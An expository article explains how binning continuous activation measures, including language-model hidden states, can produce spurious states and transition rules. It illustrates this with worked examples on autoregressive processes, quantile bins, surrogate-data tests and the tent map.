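# How binning continuous activation measures can produce apparent states and transition rules

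## From a continuous signal to states and transition rules

Symbolic time-series analysis is a family of methods that replace a continuous measurement with a sequence of labels and then study the order of the labels. For example, a heart rate becomes "low" or "high", and a brain scan becomes a sequence of numbered patterns. Physicists, neuroscientists and people who study language models use these methods because labels are quick to compute with, less affected by measurement noise and easy to read. Labeling also makes gradual changes look like sudden jumps, so a table of which label follows which looks like the transition rules of a system with a few distinct states. The system may really have such states, but the same table can also come from a quantity that varies smoothly, or from where the researcher placed the boundaries between labels.

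Daw, Finney and Tracy (2002), in *A review of symbolic analysis of experimental data*, trace symbolic analysis to Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 described paths on curved surfaces as strings of symbols and identified a finite set of symbol pairs that can never occur. They note that a symbolic theory suits code words, DNA bases and coin flips, which are already discrete. Applying it to systems with continuous states needs more justification, although they report many successes.

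### From recordings to labels

A neural network computes in layers, and at each step a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The researcher first decides what counts as a step. In a language model, a step may be one token (a word or piece of a word) or something longer. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), for example, takes one vector per sentence of the model's written reasoning, at the sentence's last token.

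These vectors often have thousands of entries, so the next step is to compute an activation measure, meaning a number or short list that stands in for them. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses two: how much a layer's vector changes from one generation step to the next, and how much the vector changes from one layer to the next within a step. Suppose a researcher records eleven successive vectors and computes the distance between neighbours. That gives ten values, here invented and in arbitrary units:

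| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Label | L | L | L | H | H | H | H | H | L | L |

The bottom row already contains a partition, a division of the possible values into labelled regions. This one uses a fixed threshold at the mean, 5.0, with L for lower values and H for higher ones. Daw and colleagues list the mean, the midpoint and the median among the usual ad hoc choices. No change in behaviour marks 5.0 here, but some systems do have such a change, which makes a better threshold. A block dragged over a dry surface either sticks or slips, and many nerve cells begin to oscillate only above an excitability threshold.

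Quantile binning places the cuts so that every bin holds the same number of values. With two bins, the cut is the median, 4.85, and the ten labels do not change. Because the method fills all bins equally whatever the data look like, the equal frequency of the resulting "states" is not a finding about the data.

K-means clustering uses the data to set the cut points but does not use the order of the values. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres. It then gives each point the label of its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing. If the centres start at the extremes, 2.1 and 8.2, the algorithm puts the five lowest values in one cluster and the five highest in the other, moves the centres to 3.22 and 6.78, and stops because no label changes.

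K-means does not test whether clusters exist. It will divide even points scattered evenly over a square into k compact groups. *Mind the Gap* (2017), a study of global development, ran the algorithm on the same country data with k set to 2 and then to 6, and got two groups and then six. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) examined how convincing such groups can look. They simulated 2,000 points in six variables with no groups, once as plain random data and once as a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Both times k-means returned clusters with distinct average profiles. But different random starts produced different clusters, a sign that the groups were not real. On an index where 1 means identical groupings, agreement between runs averaged only 0.33 and 0.34.

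That warning disappeared once the variables were correlated. K-means then split a single elongated cloud into the same two halves on every run, with an agreement of 1.00. A second index, the silhouette, compares how close a point lies to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. It did better, scoring just above 0.26 for the two halves and 0.82 for data drawn from five separate groups. But in a simulation of five cell types, two of them deliberately similar, the silhouette was highest at k = 2. Repeatable clusters are therefore weak evidence of groups, particularly in neural recordings, where measures tend to be correlated.

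A hidden Markov model uses the order of observations in time to assign them labels. It assumes that the data depend on an unobserved Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) defines the model by the probabilities of starting in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and the probabilities of the observations each state produces. Speech recognition is the standard application. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the unobserved states there are phonemes and the observations are measured sound signals.

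Fitting usually begins with a guess at all these probabilities. The algorithm estimates how likely each latent state is at each moment, given the observations, then uses those estimates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps. Finally, it labels each moment with its most probable state. If the distance had dipped to 4.8 for one step in the middle of the high stretch, k-means would have labelled that step L. A hidden Markov model whose states rarely switch would probably have kept H, because it also uses the neighbouring steps as evidence. As with k-means, the researcher usually sets the number of states beforehand, and the fit returns that many.

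### Counting transitions

Any partition produces a symbol sequence, here LLLHHHHHLL. A transition matrix gives the probability that one label follows another at the next step, and the researcher estimates it by counting transitions. The ten labels contain nine transitions. Four start from L, and three of those lead to L. Five start from H, and four of those lead to H.

| | Next: L | Next: H |
|---|---|---|
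| **Now: L** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| **Now: H** | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

A researcher might then interpret L as "settled" and H as "searching", and read off a small state grammar (a set of rules about which labels follow which) in which both states persist and switches are rare. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) follows this route on real data. It clusters the steps of a language model's reasoning, summarizes by hand what the steps in each cluster have in common, and estimates a transition matrix between the clusters.

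The matrix looks back one label. The Markov order of a sequence is the number of past labels needed to predict the next one as well as the whole past does. Independent coin tosses have order zero. To look back m labels, a researcher counts how often each string of m labels occurs and how often each label comes next:

P(next label c | last m labels u) = (times c follows u) / (times u occurs with a successor)

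*PRISM* (2026) applies this formula to reasoning steps that a language model has sorted into four categories. With four labels, the table has 4 rows at order one, 16 at order two and 64 at order three, so the number of observations per row falls quickly. In the ten-value series, the pair LH occurs once, so any second-order rule about it would be based on a single observation.

Any sequence yields a first-order transition matrix, so having one is not evidence that the process is first-order. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026), for example, models its sequence of reasoning clusters as a first-order Markov chain. Testing that assumption requires checking whether the last two or three labels predict the next one better than the last label alone, on data not used to estimate the matrix. The result depends on the partition as well as on the system. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics,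 Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, note that a coarse partition may need a chain of unlimited order to express the dynamics, while a first-order chain can approximate them as the partition becomes finer. Merging labels can also create memory in a sequence where the next label depended only on the present one, unless the chain is lumpable, meaning that the merged groups again form a Markov chain.

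The sampling rate also affects the matrix. If the researcher measured the same curve twice as often, adding a halfway value between each pair of neighbours, the chance of staying in H would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and the chance of staying in L from 0.75 to 0.88, even though the system had not changed. Daw and colleagues treat long runs of one symbol as a usual sign of over-sampling and recommend spacing the samples further apart.

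### Surrogate data

To find out whether states are needed to explain a rule, researchers apply the same procedure to surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real recording and are otherwise random. In the test Tan and colleagues describe, the researcher states a null hypothesis, generates many surrogate series consistent with it, computes the same statistic on each, and checks whether the real value falls outside the spread of the surrogate values. The meaning of a positive result depends on which properties the surrogates keep.

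Shuffling puts the measurements in random order, which preserves their distribution but destroys every relation between one moment and the next. Five Ls and five Hs can be arranged in 252 different orders, and only 10 of those have two switches or fewer, so chance alone would produce so few switches about 4 per cent of the time. The persistence in the ten-value series is therefore significant by the customary 5 per cent standard. But the test shows only that order matters, in this case that neighbouring values resemble each other, which is true of practically every physical or biological signal sampled at a reasonable rate. Thomas Schreiber and Andreas Schmitz write in *Surrogate time series* that independence is "not an interesting null hypothesis for most time series problems". For tests of clustering, *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) recommends null models more complex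 than a uniform or Gaussian distribution when the data have autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past.

Autoregressive surrogates keep more. They come from a model in which each moment is a linear function of the previous one plus noise:

x(t) = A·x(t−1) + ε(t)

Here x(t) is the list of measurements at time t, A is a fixed matrix and ε(t) is Gaussian noise. The researcher estimates A and the noise covariance from the recording, starts from a randomly chosen moment in it, and runs the equation forward. The output approximately reproduces how the channels vary together and how each moment depends on the last. *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity* gives the general form, in which x(t) depends on the previous p moments. The process has no discrete states, because the same linear rule applies at every step.

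Phase-randomized surrogates preserve the linear correlations at all lags. A Fourier transform rewrites the recording as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (its position in time). The researcher keeps the amplitudes, randomizes the phases, and transforms back. Because the amplitudes determine the autocorrelation, the surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the recording, apart from small numerical errors. *Surrogate data analyses of the energy landscape analysis of resting-state brain activity* (Hosaka, Hieda and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for several channels, which adds the same random phase to every channel at a given frequency and so also preserves the correlations between channels.

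Schreiber and Schmitz generated a series by the rule x(t) = 0.9·x(t−1) + noise and took the cube of each value as the measurement. Cubing exaggerates large values, so the plot shows quiet stretches broken by sharp bursts, which a threshold would turn into a "quiet" state and a "burst" state. A surrogate series with the same values and the same autocorrelation has the same kind of bursts, so a simple process can account for them. Plain phase randomization would not have shown this because it pulls the values towards a Gaussian distribution, so the surrogate also had to match the distribution of the measured values.

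Neither outcome of these tests shows whether the signal has states. Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI*, point out that autoregressive and phase-randomized surrogates both assume a process that is stationary (its statistics do not change over time), linear and Gaussian. Real data can differ from the surrogates by violating any of these assumptions, without switching between states. A stationary process can also have states. A hidden Markov model with constant transition probabilities has states by definition, and it becomes stationary once it has settled. Trends add a difficulty for language models, because their reasoning has a beginning and an end. Tan and colleagues describe a variant that preserves slow trends by randomizing only the high frequencies.

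### What a transition rule is evidence for

Researchers use transition matrices to support three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the system has discrete states, that the labels are a useful summary, and that the transition rules would still hold if the signal were binned in another reasonable way.

The claim that a system has discrete states is about how the system works. The system may be metastable, staying in a few regions much longer than it takes to cross between them, or a hidden switch may select which law it follows. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* gives a demanding definition in which a state must persist, govern how the activations evolve, and be identifiable from the recorded activations. A table of label frequencies does not by itself show that the labeled states govern how the activations evolve.

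Labels can be a useful summary of a continuum. Doctors call blood pressure high or normal without supposing that patients jump between two kinds of circulation. Pinto and colleagues found two almost perfectly repeatable clusters among 8,360 students who had filled in six anxiety questionnaires and related scales. One cluster scored lower than the other on every measure. They interpreted the clusters as two parts of a continuous range of severity, useful for description but not evidence of two kinds of student. If the labels predicted something outside the data used to define them, that would be evidence that they are useful. Showing that the clusters differ on the variables used for clustering is circular, because the algorithm forms clusters that differ on those variables.

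Daw and colleagues urge researchers to check whether a rule holds under a different partition. In the ten-value series, a cut at 5 makes H the more persistent label (0.80 against 0.75). A cut at 6 gives LLLLHHHLLL, which makes L more persistent (0.83 against 0.67). The rule "searching outlasts settling" therefore depends on where the cut is placed. The rule "each label usually follows itself" holds under both cuts, but it is not evidence of states, because any slowly varying quantity obeys it. A badly placed cut can also hide the structure of a system that has plenty of it. Generating partitions, under which the full symbol sequence identifies the underlying trajectory, would avoid this problem, but they do not exist for noisy data.

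Here, a rule is an artifact, as evidence of states, when a process without states gives the same rule under the same procedure, including the preprocessing, the choice of cuts and any refitting of clusters. Such a rule may still describe the symbol sequence accurately, and the system may have states, but we can't tell from the rule whether it does. The persistence in the ten-value series is an artifact in this sense. Each value correlates with the next at about 0.65. A stateless autoregressive process with that correlation, cut at its mean, keeps its label at 73 per cent of steps, according to a formula that Daw and colleagues give for Gaussian signals. The series kept its label at seven of nine steps, or 78 per cent, and nine transitions are far too few to distinguish the two figures.

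## Quantile bins on a smooth random signal with no states

For an autoregressive process, a few formulas give the exact probability of any short string of labels. Take a single quantity that changes by the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise, with a = 0.9

The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has a variance of 0.19, which keeps the variance of x at 1 (0.81 + 0.19). Values k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9 to the power k. Like the autoregressive surrogates, the process has no states, and its Markov order is one. Statisticians call a signal reduced to "above" or "below" some level a clipped signal, and most of the formulas below come from their work on clipped Gaussian processes.

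### Two labels that persist

The median of x is 0, so a median split labels positive values high (H) and negative values low (L). Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*, use a geometric argument to find how often two neighbouring values fall on the same side. Write the first value as U and the second as a·U + √(1−a²)·V, where U and V are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Each pair (U, V) is a point on a plane, and the points spread equally in all directions around the origin. The probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the origin is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. Both labels are H when U and a·U + √(1−a²)·V are positive. Each condition selects half the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of 90° + arcsin(a). For a = 0.9 the wedge measures 154.2 degrees, so the pair HH has a probability of 0.428.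 The pair LL has the same probability by symmetry, which gives

P(same label at the next step) = 1/2 + arcsin(a)/π = 0.856

The transition matrix has 0.856 on the diagonal and 0.144 off it, whereas independent values would give 0.5 everywhere. A researcher who saw only this matrix could easily describe two stable states with rare switches. Each "state" lasts seven steps on average, compared with two for independent values. K-means with two clusters would give the same impression on a long recording, because it would also put the boundary at 0.

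A metastable system rarely visits the region between its states, whereas here x is near 0 more often than near any other value and spends about a fifth of its time within 0.25 of the cut.

The matrix contains only one number, and the autocorrelation can be recovered from it by reversing the formula, since sin(π × (0.856 − 0.5)) = 0.9. The persistence of the labels is therefore a measure of the signal's smoothness. *Effective computations of joint excursion times for stationary Gaussian processes* (2020) states more generally that clipping a Gaussian process preserves the information about its correlations.

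A transition matrix between bins can still be worth reporting when the bins are not states. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez study radio links, where signal strength drifts and a receiver can decode a message only above some level. Engineers label each time slot good or bad and model the labels as a two-state Markov chain. The labels are useful because the level affects whether the receiver can decode the message, even though the signal strength follows one rule throughout. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) bins surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds each token, and compares the transition matrices of human and machine text. This comparison only needs the matrices to differ, whether or not the bins are states.

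Leznik (2026), in *The Temporal Markov Transition Field*, interprets a heavy diagonal as a sign of a slowly drifting series or of an autoregressive process with a close to 1. A random walk is the case a = 1, so its diagonal is also heavy, but Leznik attributes a uniform matrix, in which every transition is equally likely, to a random walk. Independent values produce a uniform matrix.

A labelling rule can even produce persistence from data that have none. Harding and Pagan (2009), in *An Econometric Analysis of Some Models for Constructed Binary Time Series*, examine labels that economists construct from continuous series, such as expansion and recession or bull and bear market. One common rule changes the label to recession only after two successive quarters of decline, and to expansion only after two of growth. Suppose each quarter's growth is independent of the last and equally likely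 to be positive or negative. Labelling each quarter by the sign of its growth would give a repeat probability of 0.5. For the two-quarter rule, Harding and Pagan's formula gives 5/6, or 0.83, which is nearly the persistence of the a = 0.9 process.

### Three labels and a missing jump

Cutting x into thirds puts the boundaries at −0.431 and 0.431. If the values were independent, a third of all moves from the lowest bin would go straight to the highest. For the autoregressive process, the chance of that move is a bivariate normal integral:

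P(highest next | lowest now) = 3 ∫ φ(x) · Φ((0.9x − 0.431)/0.436) dx, for x from −∞ to −0.431

Here φ is the density of the standard Gaussian distribution and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. The number 0.436 is the standard deviation of the noise. The Φ term is the chance that the next value exceeds 0.431 when the present value is x, and the factor of 3 restricts the average to the lowest third. The result is 0.0056, or about half a per cent. The full matrix, rounded, is:

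| | Next: lowest | Next: middle | Next: highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now: lowest** | 0.804 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| **Now: middle** | 0.190 | 0.619 | 0.190 |
| **Now: highest** | 0.006 | 0.190 | 0.804 |

Direct jumps are rare because the middle bin is wide compared with a typical step. From the top of the lowest bin, x can skip the middle bin only if the noise exceeds 0.82, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. From the median of the lowest bin, at −0.97, the noise must exceed 1.30, which happens about once in 700 steps.

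A recording of 200 steps will contain fewer than one direct jump on average, counting both directions, so many recordings will contain none. The researcher may then infer the rule "low must pass through middle", and perhaps call the middle bin a gateway or transitional state. The middle bin is less persistent than the others (0.619 against 0.804) because x can leave it through two boundaries instead of one, but its lower persistence would seem to support the researcher's interpretation.

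Shuffled surrogates jump directly 33 per cent of the time, so comparing the data with them would make the rule look highly significant. Autoregressive surrogates would jump about as rarely as the data. Moves up and down are equally common in this process, so a one-way rule would have to come from something else, such as a trend. For longer strings of labels, *Orthant probabilities and Gaussian Markov processes* (1986) gives a method for computing the probability that 20 or more successive values of such a process lie between any chosen limits.

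### Memory that the signal does not have

Since x has Markov order one, we might expect the same of its labels. A formula for three Gaussian variables shows that this is wrong. If their means are zero and their correlations are r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, the probability that all three are positive is

1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃)/4π

*On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits this formula to a 1953 paper by David, and Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, applies it to the autoregressive process. For three successive values, r₁₂ and r₂₃ are 0.9 and r₁₃ is 0.81, so HHH has a probability of 0.3784. To get LHH, reverse the sign of the first variable, which also reverses its correlations with the other two. The two 0.9 terms then cancel, leaving 1/8 − arcsin(0.81)/4π, or 0.0499. Dividing by the probabilities of the pairs HH and LH gives the chance that the third label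 is H:

P(H | previous H, present H) = 0.3784/0.4282 = 0.884

P(H | previous L, present H) = 0.0499/0.0718 = 0.695

The next label therefore depends strongly on the previous label as well as the current one. With about 400 labels, a standard likelihood-ratio test would usually reject a first-order chain in favour of a second-order one. The researcher might conclude that the system "commits" to a state after entering it.

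This happens because a label does not record how far the value is from the cut. If the previous label was L and the present one is H, then x has just crossed 0 and is probably still close to it, with an average of 0.28. If both labels are H, the average is 0.89, and the noise is much less likely to push the next value below 0. The previous label helps only as a clue to the present value, so it would add nothing if we knew x.

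Longer runs carry more of the same information. Majumdar, Bray and Ehrhardt calculated how the probability of staying on one side decays over many steps in *Persistence of a Continuous Stochastic Process with Discrete-Time Sampling*. For a = 0.8, an H repeats with probability 0.795 given only the present label, and 0.825 if the previous label was also H. Their result gives 0.852 after a very long run of H. The apparent commitment to the "state" therefore grows with time spent in it, then levels off.

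No finite number of past labels is enough for an exact prediction. Slud (1989) proved this in *Clipped Gaussian processes are never M-step Markov* for every stationary Gaussian sequence whose values are not independent, wherever the cut is. Slud also showed that a clipped sequence can have exactly the autocorrelations of a Markov sequence without being one. The autocorrelations of the labels therefore do not establish their Markov order, although Harding and Pagan infer from them that clipping an autoregressive process of order k gives labels of Markov order k. In the present example, even the autocorrelations do not fit a first-order chain. The labels have a correlation of 0.713 at one step, so a two-state chain would have a correlation of 0.713², or 0.508, at two steps, but the actual correlation is 0.601.

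*Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It clips a second-order autoregressive process at zero, giving labels of −1 and +1, and treats the labels as having Markov order two. It gets the transition probabilities by putting the labels into the autoregressive equation in place of the continuous values. This defines a new process that has order two but differs from the clipped process. In our example, the same substitution would set every high value to exactly 1 and give a repeat probability of 0.98 instead of 0.856.

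Krishnamachari and Gutierrez compared the lengths of runs in simulated clipped signals with those a Markov chain would produce, using total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event). For a process with a = 0.905, the distance was 0.23 for a first-order chain and 0.10 for a second-order one. A chain that uses the previous two labels captures much of the pattern, so a researcher who compares only orders one and two may choose a second-order grammar for a first-order signal.

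Statisticians also use "long memory" to mean correlations that decay slowly, as a power of the time lag. The labels do not have long memory in this sense, since correlations in the autoregressive process decay exponentially, and so do correlations between its labels. *The effect of round-off error on long memory processes* (2011) shows that taking the sign of a Gaussian process preserves long memory if the process has it.

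Merging discrete patterns has a similar effect. *On the mathematical consequences of binning spike trains* (2016) considers a neuron whose spikes follow a first-order Markov chain and joins every two time steps into one bin. The label 1 then covers three patterns: a spike in the first step, in the second, or in both. What follows depends on which pattern occurred, so the binned series generally loses the Markov property and acquires memory of variable length. Wolf and Rey tested for such a loss in *On the lumpability of regional income convergence*, where they estimated a Markov chain for the incomes of US states and checked whether different quantile groupings preserved the Markov property.

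### The effect of the sampling rate

The value of a depends on the signal and on how often the researcher measures it. Majumdar and colleagues treat x as a continuous process that relaxes towards zero at a rate μ. Measurements at intervals of ΔT then follow the autoregressive rule with a = exp(−μΔT). Doubling the sampling rate changes a from 0.9 to √0.9, and keeping every second value changes it to 0.81. The same formulas give the label statistics for each choice:

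| Sampling | a | Same label next | H after H, H | H after L, H | Lowest third straight to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 0.949 | 0.898 | 0.920 | 0.701 | 0.0004 |
| As above | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.695 | 0.006 |
| Every 2nd value | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.830 | 0.682 | 0.028 |
| Every 10th value | 0.349 | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.596 | 0.198 |
| Independent values | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

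The first four rows describe the same process. When it is sampled frequently, it seems to have two stable states and a strict rule against skipping the middle third. When only every tenth value is kept, one move in five from the lowest third goes directly to the highest, and a second label of memory makes little difference. Researchers comparing transition matrices from two recordings, or from two language models whose "steps" differ in length, therefore need to match the sampling before interpreting any difference.

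Even when persistence is converted to real time, it still depends on the sampling rate. In units of the original interval, an average run lasts 4.9 steps when x is sampled twice as often, 7.0 with the original sampling and 26 when only every tenth value is kept. Coarse sampling misses occasions when x crosses the cut and returns between two measurements, and faster sampling keeps detecting more of them. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez show that, once sampling is frequent, the apparent duration for this kind of process shrinks with the square root of the sampling interval. Sampling four times as often roughly halves it, so these "states" have no lifetime independent of the sampling interval.

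This holds because the underlying path is jagged at fine scales, even though its neighbouring values are similar. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez also study a Gaussian process with smooth paths, whose correlation at time lag τ is exp(−τ²/T²). With a cut at the mean, its average run approaches about 2.2T as sampling gets faster. Ehrhardt, Bray and Majumdar, in a sequel on non-Markov processes, likewise conclude that discrete sampling affects smooth processes such as diffusion less than it affects a random walker. A duration that changes with the sampling interval is therefore a warning sign, but a stable duration is weak evidence of states, because a smooth signal with no states also has a stable duration.

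### Equal occupancy and equal persistence

Quantile bins add some regularities of their own, starting with equal occupancy, meaning that every bin holds the same number of values whatever the data. *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* (2015) describes the Markov transition field, a method that turns a time series into an image, starting from the matrix of transitions between quantile bins. Leznik illustrates a version of this method with twelve values, four in each of three bins called Low, Mid and High. *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't* (2026) describes percentile bins for household incomes. Equal occupancy is useful there because the researcher wants to follow changes in rank.

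With two equally occupied bins, the labels L and H must also have almost the same chance of repeating. This is because switches from L to H and from H to L alternate, so their numbers differ by at most one in any sequence, and both labels are equally common. The finding that "the two states are equally stable" therefore follows from the median split, and it would also hold for a heart rate, a share price or a series of coin tosses.

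Moving the cut changes the finding. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez give a formula for any threshold in terms of Owen's T-function, an integral that standard software can evaluate. With the cut one standard deviation above the mean, the low label repeats with probability 0.949 and the high label with probability 0.728, so their runs last 19.5 and 3.7 steps on average. The process that seemed to have two equally stable states now seems to have a long resting state and short bursts of activity. The ratio of the two durations, 5.3, equals the ratio of the time x spends below the cut (84 per cent) to the time it spends above it (16 per cent).

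## A chaotic map cut at the wrong threshold

The labels of an autoregressive signal persist because neighbouring values are similar. The tent map has no such similarity and no noise, yet one choice of threshold gives it a strict rule about which label can follow which. The map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns another:

T(x) = 2x if x is at most 1/2, and T(x) = 2(1 − x) if x is above 1/2

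Its graph rises to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, like a tent. Each value fixes the next one exactly, but small differences double at almost every step, so two nearby starting points soon follow unrelated paths. This sensitivity makes the map chaotic. Symbolic dynamics is the branch of mathematics that represents the path of such a system by a sequence of labels. Adler (1996), in *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions*, compares this to writing a real number as a string of decimal digits, and adds that the labels are useful only if the partition has special properties. Here are ten steps from 0.23 with two different thresholds:

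| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Cut at 1/2 | L | L | H | L | L | H | H | H | H | L |
| Cut at 2/3 | L | L | H | L | L | L | H | L | H | L |

Over a long run, almost every starting point gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values that land in any interval come from two intervals half as long, one on each side of 1/2, so an even spread stays even. The probability that a value falls in an interval therefore equals the interval's length, and the cut at 2/3 separates the top third of the values, as a quantile bin would.

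### The cut at one half

With the cut at 1/2, the labels behave like tosses of a fair coin because the map stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it. For example, the points that produce the word HH lie between 1/2 and 3/4, and the points in the lower half that map into that range lie between 1/4 and 3/8. Adding an L at the front therefore halves the length from 1/4 to 1/8. Each further label halves it again, so each of the 2ⁿ words of n labels corresponds to one interval of length 1/2ⁿ. All words occur, words of the same length are equally likely, and past labels do not help to predict the next one.

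The topological entropy of a set of sequences measures how fast the number of possible words grows with their length. If N(n) is the number of different words of length n, then

h = limit of ln N(n) / n as n grows

Here N(n) is 2ⁿ, so h is ln 2, or 0.693, the highest value two labels can have.

The cut at 1/2 is a generating partition, which means that the infinite sequence of labels identifies the starting point, apart from a few points that fall exactly on a boundary. Ten labels locate the starting point to within 1/1024. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) treats this property of the partition as a definition of a good measuring device, because repeated readings recover the information that one coarse reading loses.

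A Markov partition is a stricter kind of generating partition. Strelioff and Crutchfield's *How Random is a Coin Toss?* uses a definition in which the map must carry each region exactly onto a union of regions, and no two points of a region may land in the same place. The cut at 1/2 meets both conditions. The logistic map x → 3.9x(1 − x), however, has a single peak at 1/2, and a cut there is generating but not Markov. Its values settle between about 0.095 and 0.975, and the map carries the lower region onto the stretch from 0.335 to 0.975, which covers only part of the lower region.

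### The cut at two thirds

If x is above 2/3, the next value, 2(1 − x), is below 2/3, so with the cut at 2/3, H never follows H. This is the only restriction, because the function maps the lower region onto the whole interval and the upper region onto the lower one. Adding L to the front of any possible sequence therefore gives another possible sequence, as does adding H to the front of any possible sequence that starts with L.

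This makes the words easy to count. A word ends either in L, after any possible word one label shorter, or in LH, after any possible word two labels shorter:

N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2)

The counts are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, which grow by a factor approaching (1 + √5)/2. The topological entropy is the logarithm of that factor, 0.481.

The labels also form an exact first-order Markov chain. From L, values below 1/3 stay in L and those above it move to H, each with probability 0.5. H is always followed by L. Earlier labels don't help predict the next one because, whatever they were, the present value is equally likely to be anywhere in its region.

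The partition is nevertheless neither Markov nor generating. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are both labeled L and both map to 0.8, so their label sequences are identical. The same is true of any x between 1/3 and 2/3 and its mirror image 1 − x. Each LH in the sequence could therefore have started from either of two equally likely values, and the labels lose the one bit that would distinguish them. LH starts at a third of all steps, so the labels lose an average of a third of the one bit that the map generates per step.

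### What the rule describes

With the cut at 2/3, H never follows H, although this cut loses a third of the information. The cut at 1/2 keeps all the information and produces no such rule. The rule is true of the map and the threshold together, and it allows correct predictions. It becomes misleading when a researcher takes H for a state that the system enters and must then leave, much as a nerve cell cannot fire twice in quick succession. The map's formula changes at 1/2, and nothing in the map changes at 2/3. Even if the two branches of the formula are treated as states, they follow each other at random. The logistic map 4x(1 − x) has no branches, and it obeys the same rule when cut at 0.75.

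Surrogate data would not reveal the mistake. The tent map sends x and 1 − x to the same value, so deviations above and below the mean cancel, and the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag. Shuffled, autoregressive and phase-randomized surrogates would therefore all resemble independent values, in which a value in the top third is followed by another a third of the time. This never happens in the real series, so the test would decisively reject the surrogates, but only because the map is nonlinear.

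The labels from the cut at 1/2 can also mislead. Because they look like coin tosses, a researcher who saw only the labels might conclude that the signal is noise, even though each value determines the next.

A correct cut can also show a grammar. In the logistic map with parameter 3.9, cut at its peak, LLL never occurs, because even the lowest value the map settles into, 0.095, rises to 0.335 and then to 0.87, which is above the cut. Arola-Fernández and Lacasa (2023) explain in *Irreversibility of symbolic time series* that the set of forbidden words is different for each value of the map's parameter. Such a grammar is stronger evidence about the system than the rule at 2/3, because the words from a generating partition give the map's entropy. But the map is still one smooth formula with no discrete states.

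### Moving the threshold

For the tent map, the lengths of intervals give the transition probabilities at any cut:

| Cut | Share of values in H | H after H | H after L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.333 |

If H means the top 40 per cent instead of the top third, H follows itself a quarter of the time, so the rule that H never follows H no longer holds. If H means the top quarter, the rule still holds. A researcher who checked only higher thresholds would report that the rule is robust, so the threshold has to be moved in both directions. In a metastable system, moving the threshold within the rarely visited region between states would change few labels, whereas in the tent map every shift of 0.01 relabels one value in a hundred.

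Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied how misplacing the threshold affects topological entropy. They cut the tent map at 1/2 + d for 1,024 values of the misplacement d between −1/2 and 1/2. For each value, they counted the different words of 4 to 18 labels in a trajectory of about a million points.

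The entropy was close to ln 2 at d = 0 and zero at the two ends, where only one label remains. In between, the curve resembles a devil's staircase, with many flat steps at different heights, and it rises as well as falls as |d| grows. We might expect a steady fall, because a cut at distance |d| from the middle gives the same label to both points in every mirror-image pair closer to the middle than that.

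It can go up because a word that disappears may return on a different path. With the cut at 3/8, LHHHL occurs, for example, on the path 0.361, 0.723, 0.555, 0.89, 0.22. At 5/16 the first of these values becomes H, and no other path produces the word. At 1/4 the word occurs again, on the path 0.129, 0.258, 0.515, 0.97, 0.06. Solving the inequalities shows that the word is missing for every cut between 2/7 and 6/17 (about 0.286 and 0.353).

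To confirm the numerical curve, Bollt and colleagues also calculated the entropy for cuts at fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 3/8. They represented the map as a graph with short words as nodes and possible steps as arrows. They then relabelled the arrows for the misplaced cut and rearranged the graph so that no node had two outgoing arrows with the same label. The entropy is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the resulting graph's transition matrix. For the cut at 2/3, that matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its largest eigenvalue is again (1 + √5)/2.

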